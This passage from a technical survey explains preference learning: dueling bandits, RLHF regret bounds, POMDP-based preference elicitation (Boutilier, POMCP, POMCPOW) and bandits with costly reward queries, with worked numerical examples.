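- The von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that wins at least half the time against any single option.

Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51%, and B to C 90%. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average chance of winning is almost 70%, compared with 51% for A. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, there is no Condorcet winner, and the von Neumann winner is a lottery that gives each option probability one third.

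In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study preferences that can form such cycles. They seek a Nash equilibrium, which here means a lottery that no other lottery beats. They also add a regularization penalty, which in language-model training can keep the model from drifting too far from a reference version. Earlier proofs of very low regret in this setting required the penalty to be the KL divergence, but Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty works. With such a penalty, a greedy rule that always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate has regret that grows with the square of $\ln T$, provided the options vary enough in every feature. They also analyse explore-then-commit, which gathers comparisons for a fixed period and then stops learning. Its regret grows faster, as $\sqrt{T}$, but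 depends less on the number of features when the set of options is well balanced.

### Regret when both options count

Regret is less straightforward when the system shows two options at once. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the two standard definitions. If $u^*$ is the utility of the best option and the system shows $i$ and $j$, the regret for that round is

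$$\text{average: } u^* - \frac{u(i) + u(j)}{2}, \qquad \text{weak: } u^* - \max\{u(i), u(j)\}.$$

If a system shows the best restaurant, worth 1, beside another worth 0.4, the average regret is 0.3 and the weak regret is 0. Weak regret suits a person who takes the option they like and ignores the other. Average regret is more suitable if they have to sit through both, as when they listen to two songs before choosing. Average regret falls to zero only if the system shows the best option twice, which leaves the person no choice to make.

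Neither definition includes the burden of answering questions. Boutilier's POMDP penalizes a query even if its options are hypothetical. In a dueling bandit the options are real, and the only penalty is for showing bad ones. Dueling bandits therefore suit systems whose questions are part of the service, such as a chatbot that offers two answers and continues with the one the user picks. They suit the London agent poorly because it asks first and books later, and must decide when to stop asking.

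### Relative UCB, step by step

Relative UCB, which Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014, applies the UCB idea to each pair of options. It looks for the Condorcet winner.

1. For each pair, calculate the share of comparisons that $i$ has won against $j$, and add the bonus $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / n_{ij}}$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the two have met. The result is an upper bound on $i$'s chance of beating $j$. An option's bound against itself is 0.5.
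2. List the options whose bound is at least 0.5 against every other option. Each of these could still be the Condorcet winner.
3. Pick one of them as the champion.
4. Choose as the challenger the option with the highest bound against the champion.
5. Show the two options, record which one the person prefers, and start again.

For example, a person is choosing among three lunch places, A, B and C. After 30 comparisons, A has won 7 of 10 against B and all 10 against C, and B has won 6 of 10 against C. With $\alpha = 0.51$ and $t = 31$, the bonus is 0.42 for every pair. C's bound against A is 0 + 0.42, which is below 0.5, so C can't be the champion. B's bound against A is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, so B is still a candidate, as is A. Whichever of the two becomes the champion, the other is the strongest challenger, so the system compares A with B.

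If B continues to win 30% of these comparisons, the system stops showing it once it has compared B with A about 56 times. The strongest challenger to A is then A itself, with a bound of 0.5, so the system shows A twice. As $\ln t$ slowly grows, B's bound rises back above 0.5 and the system compares A and B again. The rule makes sensible choices, but it asks more questions about lunch than one person would answer. It is better suited to a service that can pool answers from thousands of customers, if they have similar tastes.

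Thompson sampling can also work with comparisons. For example, the crude method in Vendrov and colleagues' film experiment drew two utility functions at random and compared the options with the highest utility under each. This method never calculates the value of a question, but both options are plausible favourites, and they differ only if the system is unsure which is better.

### Comparisons for language models

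Relative UCB keeps a separate record for each pair of options, which doesn't work if the options change every time. Each prompt to a language model has its own possible responses, and most of them will never appear again. A contextual dueling bandit instead learns a utility function over features of the options. In learning from human feedback, the prompt is the context, two responses are the arms, and the user says which is better. Zhang and colleagues say this framework underlies much of the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

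Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, use a typical algorithm of this kind. It describes each option $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x)$ and assumes that its utility is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top \phi(x)$. Leaving delays aside, each round works like this:

1. Estimate the weights $\theta$ from all the answers so far by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.
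2. Take the option with the highest estimated utility as the first option, $x_1$.
3. Take as the second option the $x$ that maximizes

$$\hat\theta^\top\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x_1)\big) + b\,\big\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_1)\big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

4. Show both options and record the answer.
5. Update the matrix $V$, which keeps track of the features in which earlier pairs have differed.

The first term in step 3 favours a second option that may be as good as the first. The second term is the UCB bonus, scaled by $b$, which is large if the two options differ in features that earlier comparisons have rarely tested. Suppose the features are the length and formality of a response, and $V$ has 50 on its diagonal for length, 2 for formality, and zeros elsewhere. A difference of 1 in formality then gives a bonus of $b/\sqrt{2} = 0.71b$, five times the $b/\sqrt{50} = 0.14b$ for the same difference in length. The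 algorithm therefore tends to test formality, and what it learns applies to every later response.

### Lopsided comparisons

Comparisons reveal little about the size of a gap when the better option nearly always wins. Zhang and colleagues call this saturation.

The theory measures it by a constant $\kappa$, one divided by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest possible utility gap. Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ is already above 22,000 if utilities range from −5 to 5. With $d$ features, earlier algorithms had regret bounds of about $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, so the comparison with the largest possible gap inflated the bound for every round.

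This is too pessimistic, because a good algorithm soon stops making such comparisons. Once both options are close to the best one, they are also close to each other, and the curve is steepest there. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, chooses both options together. It adds their estimated utilities to a bonus for how much the plausible utility functions disagree about the gap between them. An option has no gap with itself, so showing it twice earns no bonus. The researchers prove that for linear utilities, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about

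$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3.$$

The first term matches a known lower bound, and the researchers conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as seeing the rewards directly. That is true in the long run, but with ten features and utilities from −5 to 5, the second term is about 22 million, and the first term stays smaller until about 5 trillion rounds. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than almost all of its competitors, and one earlier method came close. Those simulations are better evidence for its practical use than the bound.

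Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result with a different algorithm, SI-CDB. It first picks the option that appears best, then an opponent with a high estimated utility whose gap from the first is uncertain. For linear utilities between $-B$ and $B$, the regret is at most about $d\sqrt{BT} + \kappa^2 d^2B^2$. The large constant $\kappa$ again affects only the term that doesn't grow with $T$, although here it is squared. Both papers also cover nonlinear utility functions. SI-CDB needs a lot of computation because in every round it must search over all the options and all the plausible utility functions at once.

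Their proof also shows why both options should count towards regret, even for a designer who cares only about the first. If only the first counted, an algorithm could have no regret by always showing the best option first and pairing it with a terrible one, but it would learn almost nothing from the answers. If the total regret of the two options is small, the gap between them must also be small, so the comparison is informative.

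Closer options don't always make a better question. The eccentric hotels made a better question than the good ones because they differed more. Their gap was still only 0.8 with $\beta \approx 2.2$, which is far from saturation.

### Late answers

People don't always answer before the system has to make its next choice. Wang, Lu and colleagues model this with a waiting window of $M$ rounds. An answer arrives within the window with probability $\rho$, and the system stops waiting for it after that.

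Their method records a missing answer as 0 and increases the weight of the answers that arrive. Suppose people prefer the first option 60% of the time and half the answers arrive ($\rho = 0.5$). Counting missing answers as 0 gives an average of 0.3, and dividing by $\rho$ restores the correct 0.6.

The abstract gives the regret as $d\sqrt{T}$, but the bound in the theorem also grows with $\kappa$, $M$ and $1/\rho$. With a window of 100 rounds ($M = 100$) and half the answers arriving ($\rho = 0.5$), the factor $M/\rho$ alone is 200. The method also requires the designer to know $\rho$. The model assumes that delays don't depend on preferences, but real users may take longest over the choices they find hardest.

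The researchers tested the method on 29 tasks in which the system had to find the best prompt for a language model among 500 candidates. On average, it had lower regret than methods that ignored answers until they arrived or filled them in with predictions. It is somewhat surprising that reweighting did better than ignoring the missing answers, because if delays are unrelated to the answers, doing so makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias it.

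### Protecting people from bad options

Exploration shows real people options that may be poor. A company replacing a recommender that its customers trust may want to limit how much worse the new system can be while it learns. Deb and colleagues score each option by its probability of beating the best option available, so the best option scores 0.5. Each round adds the score of the better of the two options shown to a running total, which must never fall below $1-\alpha$ times the total the trusted baseline would have reached. If the baseline scores 0.4 in each round and $\alpha = 0.05$, the system's total must be at least 38 after 100 rounds.

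When rewards are visible, existing bandit algorithms stay within the limit by calculating a cautious estimate of their total reward and playing the baseline whenever exploring might break the limit. Deb and colleagues show that this method can fail badly when the feedback comes from comparisons. Answers reveal only differences between utilities, so the estimate of the total may never become precise, and the system may go on losing reward at a constant rate. Comparing the baseline with itself also teaches the system nothing, because both answers are equally likely.

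Their algorithm works with utility gaps instead. If exploring might break the limit, it shows the baseline beside the most informative partner. This is always safe under their definition, because the better of the two options is at least as good as the baseline. They prove that with high probability the system always stays within the limit, and that the fallback rounds add regret that doesn't grow with $T$. The main term is still about $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, so lopsided comparisons affect this bound in every round.

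In simulations with 50 options and $\alpha = 0.05$, an unconstrained algorithm fell to 84% of the baseline's total and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The constrained version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 39% higher. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the constrained version. The proofs don't cover the tuning used in these simulations, so the safety result is empirical.

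The limit also protects people only partly, because it applies to just the better option in each pair. A system could show a customer the baseline beside a terrible option in round after round without breaking the limit. That may be acceptable if the customer can dismiss the bad option at a glance, but less so if they have to read two long answers to find out which one is bad.

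## Planning several questions ahead

A question can have no value by itself but be useful as the first in a series. Boutilier built an example in which this is true of every question the system could ask, so a system that plans only one question ahead never asks any.

The system chooses among seven decisions, and there are seven possible outcomes. The first six outcomes are arranged in a circle, with outcome 6 next to outcome 1. The person likes one pair of neighbours, worth about 0.95 each, and values the other four at about 0.05 each. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. Each pair has its own decision, which leads to either of its two outcomes with equal probability. The seventh decision is safe because it always leads to outcome 7, which is worth about 0.75.

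With no information, the safe decision is best, because each of the others has an expected utility of 0.35. Suppose the system asks about outcome 1 and learns for certain that the person likes it. The pair must then be 1–2 or 6–1. If the system takes the decision for 1–2, it gets 0.95 if that is the right pair and 0.5 if it isn't. The average is 0.725, which is less than the safe decision's 0.75. If the person doesn't like outcome 1, four pairs remain, and the best decision for any of them has an expected utility of 0.5. The system makes the safe decision after either answer, so the EVOI is zero. By symmetry, it is also zero for the other five outcomes, so a myopic system asks nothing.

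Now let the system continue. If the person likes outcome 1, a question about outcome 2 settles which pair it is. If they don't, a question about outcome 3 splits the four remaining pairs into two and two, and one more question finishes the job. The system needs two questions a third of the time and three otherwise, or 2.67 on average. At Boutilier's query cost of 0.02, this is worth

$$0.95 - 2.67 \times 0.02 \approx 0.897.$$

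Boutilier's simulated answers are wrong 3% of the time, which lowers the value of these questions to about 0.85, still well above 0.75.

Looking two questions ahead is enough here to show that the system should start asking, because two answers identify the pair a third of the time. The system doesn't have to plan the whole conversation first.

It could also value a whole batch of questions at once. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (posted online in 2013), by Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, does this for diagnostic tests, using the statistical properties of large samples to avoid working through every sequence of results. In the seven-outcome example with perfect answers, asking about outcomes 1 to 4 always identifies the pair, so this fixed list is worth 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87. It captures about four-fifths of the benefit of choosing each question based on earlier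 answers.

### Boutilier's solver

Boutilier wanted a policy for every belief, computed before the user arrives. His program learns one function for each type of query, where a type means a standard gamble about one particular outcome. The function takes a belief and the gamble's probability $l$, and returns an estimate of what asking that question is worth. Each function is quadratic, and the program fits it by a form of approximate value iteration:

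1. Pick a belief and a question.
2. Work out the new belief after each possible answer, and use the current functions to estimate its value. This is the value of the best decision or of the best further question, whichever is higher.
3. Average these values over the answers, apply the discount factor and subtract the query cost.
4. Adjust the function for that type of question so that its estimate moves towards the result.

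One pass through these steps is called a backup. The program starts with questions followed immediately by a decision, whose values it can compute exactly. After that, the functions build on each other's estimates. In step 2, the program also has to search for the best $l$ for each type of question, which made a backup about 70 times slower.

| Outcomes | Decisions | Full backups | Seconds per backup | Total time |
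|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 160,000 | 0.074 | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 7 | 160,000 | 0.173 | 7.7 hours |
| 20 | 30 | 240,000 | 0.57 | 38 hours |

These times are for a computer from around 2000, and the program needs to do this work only once. After that, choosing a question during a conversation took a few hundredths of a second.

Boutilier measured accuracy by the Bellman error, the average difference between a function's estimate and the result of one more backup. The error was about 2.5% in the four-outcome problem, where each query cost 0.08, and about 0.025 in the seven-outcome problem, where each query cost only 0.02. An error larger than the query cost makes it hard to determine whether another question is worthwhile.

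On the seven-outcome example, the system could find sensible policies, such as asking about outcomes 6 and 5 and then choosing the decision for that pair. But in a number of runs it asked several questions about one outcome when it already had enough information to decide. Boutilier blamed this on loose approximations, as he did the loops and nonsensical questions. He left the systematic comparison with the one-step rule to a longer version of the paper.

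### An error in valuing mixed beliefs

There may be another cause. The functions cover only beliefs made of a single piece, such as a uniform distribution over a range of utilities. Each noisy answer splits the belief into more pieces, so the program needs a way to value a mixture. Boutilier's Proposition 1 provides one. If the belief consists of $b_1$ with weight $\alpha_1$ and $b_2$ with weight $\alpha_2$, the proposition states that the value of asking question $q$ is

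$$Q(q,\ \alpha_1 b_1 + \alpha_2 b_2) = \alpha_1 Q(q, b_1) + \alpha_2 Q(q, b_2).$$

The proof replaces the optimal value of the mixed belief after each answer with the weighted sum of the optimal values of its pieces. That sum is only an upper bound, because it is the value the system would get if it could use the best plan for each kind of person before it could tell them apart. The optimal value is convex in the belief because the best plan may differ from piece to piece, and the replacement would be correct only for a linear quantity, such as the expected utility of one fixed decision.

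The booking example shows how large the error can be. Treat the two types of customer as the two pieces, each with weight 0.5. If the software knew that it was serving an A type, it could book the morning flight for a utility of 1. Asking a question first would reduce this to 0.95, whatever the question. The same is true of a B type, so the formula gives

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.95.$$

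The formula gives this value, 0.95, for "Do you like to travel well?", a question that carries no information because both types answer it the same way. The true value of asking it is 0.866 − 0.05 = 0.816. The formula's value exceeds even 0.866, the most that any policy can achieve.

The formula also gives 0.95 to the useful question, "A or B?", so the software does not rank it above the useless one. If the useless question had a slightly smaller penalty, the software would keep asking it forever without gaining any information.

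That looks a lot like the loops and nonsensical questions that Boutilier reported. He also noticed that the system sometimes overestimated the value of queries, and the proposition errs in the same direction. This error may therefore have contributed to the problem, but his paper doesn't include the tests that would show how much. The booking example is an extreme case because each piece is a single type of customer. In Boutilier's experiments the pieces were ranges of utilities, and some of the system's uncertainty lay within those ranges, where the error doesn't arise. His rough quadratic functions were certainly a cause as well.

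Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *POMCPOW*, describe a well-known approximation of the same form, called QMDP, which assumes that the hidden state will become visible after the next action. This works well for many problems, but it gives the system no reason to gather information, because the next action is assumed to reveal everything anyway. In an elicitation problem, a system that uses QMDP will look for the action that lets it delay a decision with the least loss of reward.

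### Using symmetry and structure

Later researchers made planning faster by exploiting the structure of elicitation problems. In *The Permutable POMDP*, Doshi and Roy (2008) build on the observation that a system's best type of action often depends on how uncertain it is rather than what it is uncertain about. If a media player is 60% sure what the user asked for, it should probably check, whether its best guess is the television or a CD.

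The planner can therefore sort every belief from the most to the least likely goal and solve the problem only for sorted beliefs. During a conversation, the system works as follows:

1. Sort the current belief. If the probabilities are 0.1 for the CD and 0.9 for the television, the sorted belief is (0.9, 0.1).
2. Look up the best action for the sorted belief, such as "confirm the most likely goal".
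3. Translate it back into a real action: "Do you want to watch TV?"

With ten goals, one sorted belief can stand for up to 3.6 million unsorted ones. The table of leads in the booking example used the same shortcut by recording how far ahead one flight was but not which flight.

The shortcut is exact if every relabelling of the goals has a matching relabelling of the actions and answers that leaves the rewards and probabilities unchanged. The booking example meets this condition, since swapping the customer types, flights and answers changes nothing. The London agent's problem doesn't, because the penalty for a wrong booking is 0.5 for a time-saver and only 0.3 for a money-saver. Doshi and Roy suggest treating such problems as approximately symmetric, or using the symmetric solution as a starting point for the full calculation.

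They tested the method with 5 to 50 possible goals. The system could ask an open question, which the simulated user's answer identified correctly half the time, or ask the user to confirm a particular goal. It received 100 points for carrying out the right request and lost 200 for a wrong one. When the standard planner could use more beliefs as the number of goals grew, the two methods earned similar rewards, but the new one was orders of magnitude faster. When the researchers limited both to 100 beliefs, the standard planner got worse as they added goals, while the new one stayed close to optimal. It needed only 11 sorted beliefs even with 100 goals. (The comparison was with another planner, so these results don't show how much either of them gains over a one-step rule.)

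Ko and colleagues combine symmetry with the factored beliefs described earlier, which store groups of related preferences separately. A compact belief doesn't by itself give a compact policy, so their solver stores the value of each belief it samples and treats very similar beliefs as having the same value.

For each sampled belief, the solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. The initial upper bound comes from assuming that all the preferences are visible, the same optimistic assumption that QMDP makes. The optimism does no harm here, because the solver uses the upper bound only to decide which beliefs to explore. The system uses the lower bound to choose real actions. The lower bound starts as the value of deciding now or of asking one question and then deciding, whichever is higher, and planning then raises it.

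In a simulated booking dialogue with 2,401 combinations of preferences, Ko and colleagues' solver reached an expected reward of 27.5 in two seconds, while a leading general-purpose solver reached 11.3 after about two hours. Their largest problem had ten preferences with five possible values each, or almost 10 million combinations. The general-purpose solver couldn't load it. Ko and colleagues' solver found a policy with an expected reward of 6.7 in about two minutes, but when it didn't use symmetry, it took over two hours to reach 0.8.

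### Searching from the current belief

A planner can also wait until the conversation starts and consider only what might follow from the current belief. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), Silver and Veness introduced the best-known method of this kind, POMCP. It builds a tree whose branches are possible actions and observations, and estimates the value of each branch by simulation. For preference elicitation, one simulation goes like this:

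1. Draw a utility function from the belief and treat it as the person's own.
2. Choose a question or decision at the current point in the tree.
3. If it is a question, use the response model to simulate an answer from a person with that utility function, then follow the branch for that answer and choose again.
4. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it, then finish the conversation with a simple default rule, such as choosing at random.
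5. Add up the rewards and penalties, and update the average of every action along the path.

After many simulations, the system takes whichever action at the top of the tree has the highest average. If this action is a question, the system follows the branch that matches the person's real answer, and that branch becomes the top of a new tree. The utility functions from simulations that reached this branch become the new belief.

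In step 2, POMCP treats each point in the tree as a separate bandit problem and chooses by UCB1. If the search has reached point $h$ a total of $N(h)$ times and tried action $a$ there $N(ha)$ times, with average reward $V(ha)$, it picks the action with the highest

$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$

UCB1 can't learn from real bookings whose utility stays hidden. It works in a simulation because the program sampled the utility function and can calculate the reward. Trying bad options there is also harmless, since it wastes only computer time.

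Suppose that the booking software has run 100 simulations with $c = 1$:

| Action | Simulations | Average reward | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "A or B?" | 60 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Book the flexible ticket | 20 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Book the morning flight | 10 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Book the evening flight | 10 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

In the next simulation, the software books the morning flight, because ten tries are too few to rule that option out. But if it had to act now, it would ask the question.

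Exploration is particularly important for questions because their estimated value is low at first. If the software asks "A or B?" and then chooses at random among the four actions until it has booked something, the expected reward is about 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the flexible ticket. A search that always followed the best average so far could stop trying the question. The exploration bonus keeps the search returning to the question until the tree extends beyond the answers and the search finds that booking the flight the customer named is best. The average for asking then rises towards its true value of 0.866.

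Silver and Veness proved that, for a suitable $c$, the estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, provided that the belief is correct and the problem has a finite number of steps. POMCP only needs a simulator and never lists all the states. It can run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. Silver and Veness tested it on a version of Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states and a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$.

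The set of sampled utility functions can run out, however, as weighted particles can. POMCP keeps only the functions whose simulated answer matches the real one, so if each answer rules out half of those left, only about one in a thousand remains after ten questions. Silver and Veness suggest making small random changes to the remaining functions.

### When no two answers are alike

POMCP relies on different simulations producing the same answer, so that they share a branch of the search tree. This works for "A or B?" but not for a slider that can stop anywhere between 0 and 10. Each simulated slider answer is new and starts its own branch, so the tree never grows past the first question. Free-text replies would cause much the same problem, because two of them rarely match word for word.

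Progressive widening limits the number of different answers that can branch from a question to $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of times the search has visited that question. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, 100 visits allow 20 answers. Once the search reaches the limit, it reuses earlier answers, so the tree can grow deeper.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that this isn't enough. Only one simulated person gave the answer 7.3, so the branch for 7.3 contains only that person's utility function. From there on, the search treats the person's preferences as known. Running it longer doesn't fix this, because its estimates converge to the QMDP values, with the same unjustified optimism as in Proposition 1.

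Their algorithm, POMCPOW, corrects this. When a simulation reuses the answer 7.3, the program adds the current utility function to that branch, weighted by the probability that a person with that function would have given that answer. It then continues the simulation with a function drawn from the weighted set. The branch now holds a belief that covers everyone who might have answered 7.3, so the search can account for the benefit of a further question. POMCPOW also widens the set of actions gradually, which would let it handle gambles with any probability $l$.

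The version without weights had already done remarkably well on a large highway-driving problem, perhaps because a driver sees what the other cars are doing regardless of its own actions. In preference elicitation, the system gets most of its information only by asking, so this mistake is much more serious.

### Tree search for comparisons

*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies tree search to preference questions. The system asks a person to compare two options at a time, for a fixed number of rounds, and learns how much weight the person gives to criteria such as price and quality. The reward is the total reduction in the variance of the system's belief about these weights.

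The simulations covered 640 cases, with 6 to 10 options, 2 to 5 criteria, and 2 to 8 questions. The competing rules chose questions to reduce uncertainty about which option in each pair the person prefers, or about how the person ranks all the options. Each rule had a one-step and a two-step version. The table shows the number of cases in which tree search left less uncertainty than each competing rule, by three measures.

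| Competing rule | Variance of the weights | Uncertainty about pairs | Uncertainty about ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one step | 466 | 408 | 414 |
| Pairs, two steps | 465 | 419 | 406 |
| Ranks, one step | 477 | 430 | 429 |
| Ranks, two steps | 471 | 429 | 421 |
| Random | 588 | 524 | 518 |

Tree search usually did best, even on the measures that the competing methods were designed to reduce. Wang and colleagues credit its ability to consider the long-term effects of each question. But the study didn't test a one-step rule that reduces variance, so the advantage could come from tree search's different objective rather than its lookahead.

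The competing rules offer a cleaner test of looking further ahead, because their one-step and two-step versions share an objective. Looking further ahead didn't help. For the rule based on ranks, the two versions did not differ significantly. For the rule based on pairs, the one-step version left less uncertainty about pairs in 350 cases, against 290 for the two-step version, a significant difference. This may be because a deeper search compares more estimates, each with some random error, and so is more likely to choose a question that looks good by luck.

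The tree search was also probably shallow. Eight options give 28 possible comparisons, and the system ran 300 simulations before each question, or about 11 per comparison. With that many simulations, the exploration bonus in the published formula is about 1.5, whereas the variance of the initial belief, summed over the weights, is at most 0.17. Unless the program rescales its rewards, the bonus is much larger than they are. The search then spreads its simulations almost evenly over the possible first questions and chooses mostly random questions after them. A designer who uses UCB inside a tree therefore has to match the constant $c$ to the scale of the rewards.

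The tree in the published algorithm also branches only on questions, not on simulated answers. The algorithm therefore estimates the value of fixed lists of questions, although the system runs a new search after each real answer. In the booking example, always asking two questions was worth 0.818, while asking until one flight led by two answers was worth 0.866.

Because all three measures concern how much information the system has, and the number of questions was fixed, the results don't show whether planning leads to better decisions or fewer questions.

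### When looking ahead repays the computation

A system can often tell with little computation whether it needs to plan. If a question is worth asking under the one-step rule, asking it is better than deciding now, because the option of asking more can only add value. If even knowing the person's utility function exactly would not improve the decision enough to justify one question, the system should stop. Planning can affect whether the system should stop only when neither condition holds.

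| Situation | One-step rule | Most that perfect information could add | Query cost | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, answers level | Ask | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Booking, lead of one | Stop | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Booking, lead of two | Stop | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Seven outcomes | Stop | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.147 |

When the possible answers are equally likely, both rules ask, and planning gains only by handling the next step better. The one-step rule may also choose a worse question than a planner would, but this test can't detect that.

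Planning helps in the seven-outcome example because the safe option is hard to beat, the answers are useful only in combination, and the questions cost little compared with what they can gain. If each question cost more than about 0.075, the best policy there too would be to ask nothing, which is what the myopic system does.

A company that serves thousands of customers with the same model can spend hours solving it once. But Doshi and Roy point out that long computation makes it harder to adjust the policy as new data arrives. A shop whose stock changes daily, for example, may have to solve its model again each morning. Tree search avoids this by planning again from the current belief, but the customer has to wait while it runs. A two-step search or a batch calculation is a reasonable compromise if it finds the combinations that a one-step rule misses.

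More computation won't correct a bad response model. If customers repeat their mistakes, the booking policy that plans ahead does worse than one that asks once, so a designer should check whether they do before building a deeper search.

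## Deciding when to ask and when to act

A system that chooses its questions well still has to decide when to ask them and when to work. If it serves the same person for months, each day it can either do something useful for them or use the time to learn what they want. The simplest model of this choice is a row of slot machines whose payouts stay hidden unless the gambler pays to see them.

### Paying to see a reward

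Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem. In each round the system picks an arm and collects its reward, but it sees the reward only if it pays a query cost $c$. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is how well a patient does, and measuring that may take an expensive test. Regret now includes the payments:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^* - r_t + cQ_t\right)\right],$$

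where $Q_t$ is 1 if the system pays in round $t$ and 0 otherwise.

A rough calculation shows how often the system should pay. Suppose it looks at $n$ rewards and then commits to the arm that seems best. Looking costs $cn$. After $n$ observations its estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it may commit to an arm that is worse than the best one by about that much. Over $T$ rounds this loses $T/\sqrt{n}$, and the total loss is

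$$L(n) = cn + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means $c = T/(2n^{3/2})$, or

$$n = \left(\frac{T}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With 1,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the system should make about 63 queries. Queries then add 63 to the loss and mistakes add 126, for a total of 189. Substituting the best $n$ into $L(n)$ gives a loss of about $1.9\,c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With eight times as many rounds, the best $n$ is four times as large. Multiplying the query cost by eight cuts the best $n$ to a quarter and doubles the loss.

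The formal theory supports the power of $T$ in the rough calculation. Krueger and colleagues place the problem in an existing classification of games with limited feedback, where the worst-case regret is 0 or grows as $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. Ordinary bandits belong to the $\sqrt{T}$ class and bandits with paid observations to the $T^{2/3}$ class. The difference comes from nearly equal arms. In an ordinary bandit, trying the slightly worse arm loses only the small gap between them, but a paid observation costs the full $c$ however close the arms are. The classification treats $c$ as a constant, so it doesn't confirm the $c^{1/3}$ in the rough calculation.

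These are also worst cases. With two machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5, a gambler who picks one at random and never looks loses 50 on average over 1,000 rounds. Under the formula they would spend 63 on looking, so at $c = 1$ they should pick at random without looking.

### When to stop looking

The system should do all its looking at the start. If a look isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile in the next round either, because the system will have no new information and one round fewer in which to use the answer.

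Deciding when to stop is harder. Suppose the system has seen ten rewards from each of two arms, with seven successes from the first and five from the second. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, its estimates are now 0.67 and 0.50. One more observation of either arm can't reverse their order, so its EVOI is zero. A one-step rule therefore stops, even though the second arm still has almost a one in five chance of being better.

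Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic, which estimates how many looks in a row would bring the second-best arm level with the best and multiplies that number by the query cost $c$. The system keeps looking if the result is less than a tunable constant times the expected loss from committing now. In the example, the estimate is seven looks. Committing to the first arm loses about 0.02 per round on average, or 20 over the next 1,000 rounds. With the constant set to 1, the system looks again if $c$ is below about 2.9.

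The researchers compared the heuristic with three other methods over 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. The first, the knowledge gradient, values several queries at once. The second queries with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, and the third stops querying once its bandit algorithm has settled on one arm. The heuristic never quite beat all three, but its performance depended less on the query cost. The last two methods don't take that cost into account and sometimes did badly as a result.

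If actions change the system's surroundings, it also has to decide which rewards to look at. A robot whose every route starts in the same corridor gains nothing from learning how good the corridor is, because it can't avoid going there. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a Y-shaped environment where only the two end points are worth asking about. Rules that valued each reward separately did best there. In a simple chain of states, the same rules asked too much and did worse than rules that tuned a single number of looks for every state. When the query cost was high, never looking did remarkably well in the chain. (The researchers describe the work as preliminary and warn against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation.)

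### A hidden-utility bandit in full

In Krueger and colleagues' model, the system pays for a number that measures the reward exactly. In Freedman and colleagues' hidden-utility bandit, it gets a comparison from a teacher instead. The fruit example earlier left out most of this model's parts. Here they are for the system that recommends conferences to a student:

| Part | In general | In the example |
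|---|---|---|
| Items | Things whose utility the system can't see | Papers on applications (worth 8), benchmarks (5) and theory (1) |
| Arms | Sources that produce items with fixed, unknown probabilities | Three conferences, worth 6.6, 5.6 and 3.2 on average |
| Teachers | People with known β and query cost | Three professors with β of 0, 0.01 and 50, who charge nothing |
| Query profile | How likely the teacher is to compare each pair of items | Pairs chosen at random |

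Each day the system either recommends a conference and observes what kind of paper the student gets, or asks a professor to compare two kinds of paper. It chooses which professor to ask but not which kinds of paper the professor compares. The professors charge nothing, but asking one uses up a day the system could have spent making a recommendation.

The model converts directly to a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the utility function and the mix of papers at each conference, both of which are fixed. The actions are recommending a conference and asking a professor a question. A recommendation gives the conference's average utility as its reward and reveals one paper, while a question gives a negative reward and reveals one comparison.

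The system learns about the conferences from its recommendations and about the student's tastes from its questions. This weakens the argument for asking everything at the start. If several recommendations show that a conference accepts mostly benchmark papers, knowing how much the student values such papers becomes more important, and a question that wasn't worth asking last week may be worth asking now.

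### A gap that isn't worth measuring

Suppose the system has learned everything except the exact value of an application paper, $a$. The first conference is worth $0.8a + 0.2$ on average, and the second is worth $0.2a + 4$. They are equal when $0.6a = 3.8$, or $a \approx 6.33$. The system should recommend the first conference if $a$ is above this value and the second if it is below.

Freedman and colleagues use this example to show why the size of a gap can matter. Measuring it would help only slightly here, however, if $a$ is equally likely to take any value between 5 and 10. Its average is 7.5, so the system should recommend the first conference, which has an expected utility of 6.2. This recommendation is wrong if $a$ is below 6.33, but the loss is then small. On average, knowing $a$ exactly would add only 0.107 to the utility of each recommendation.

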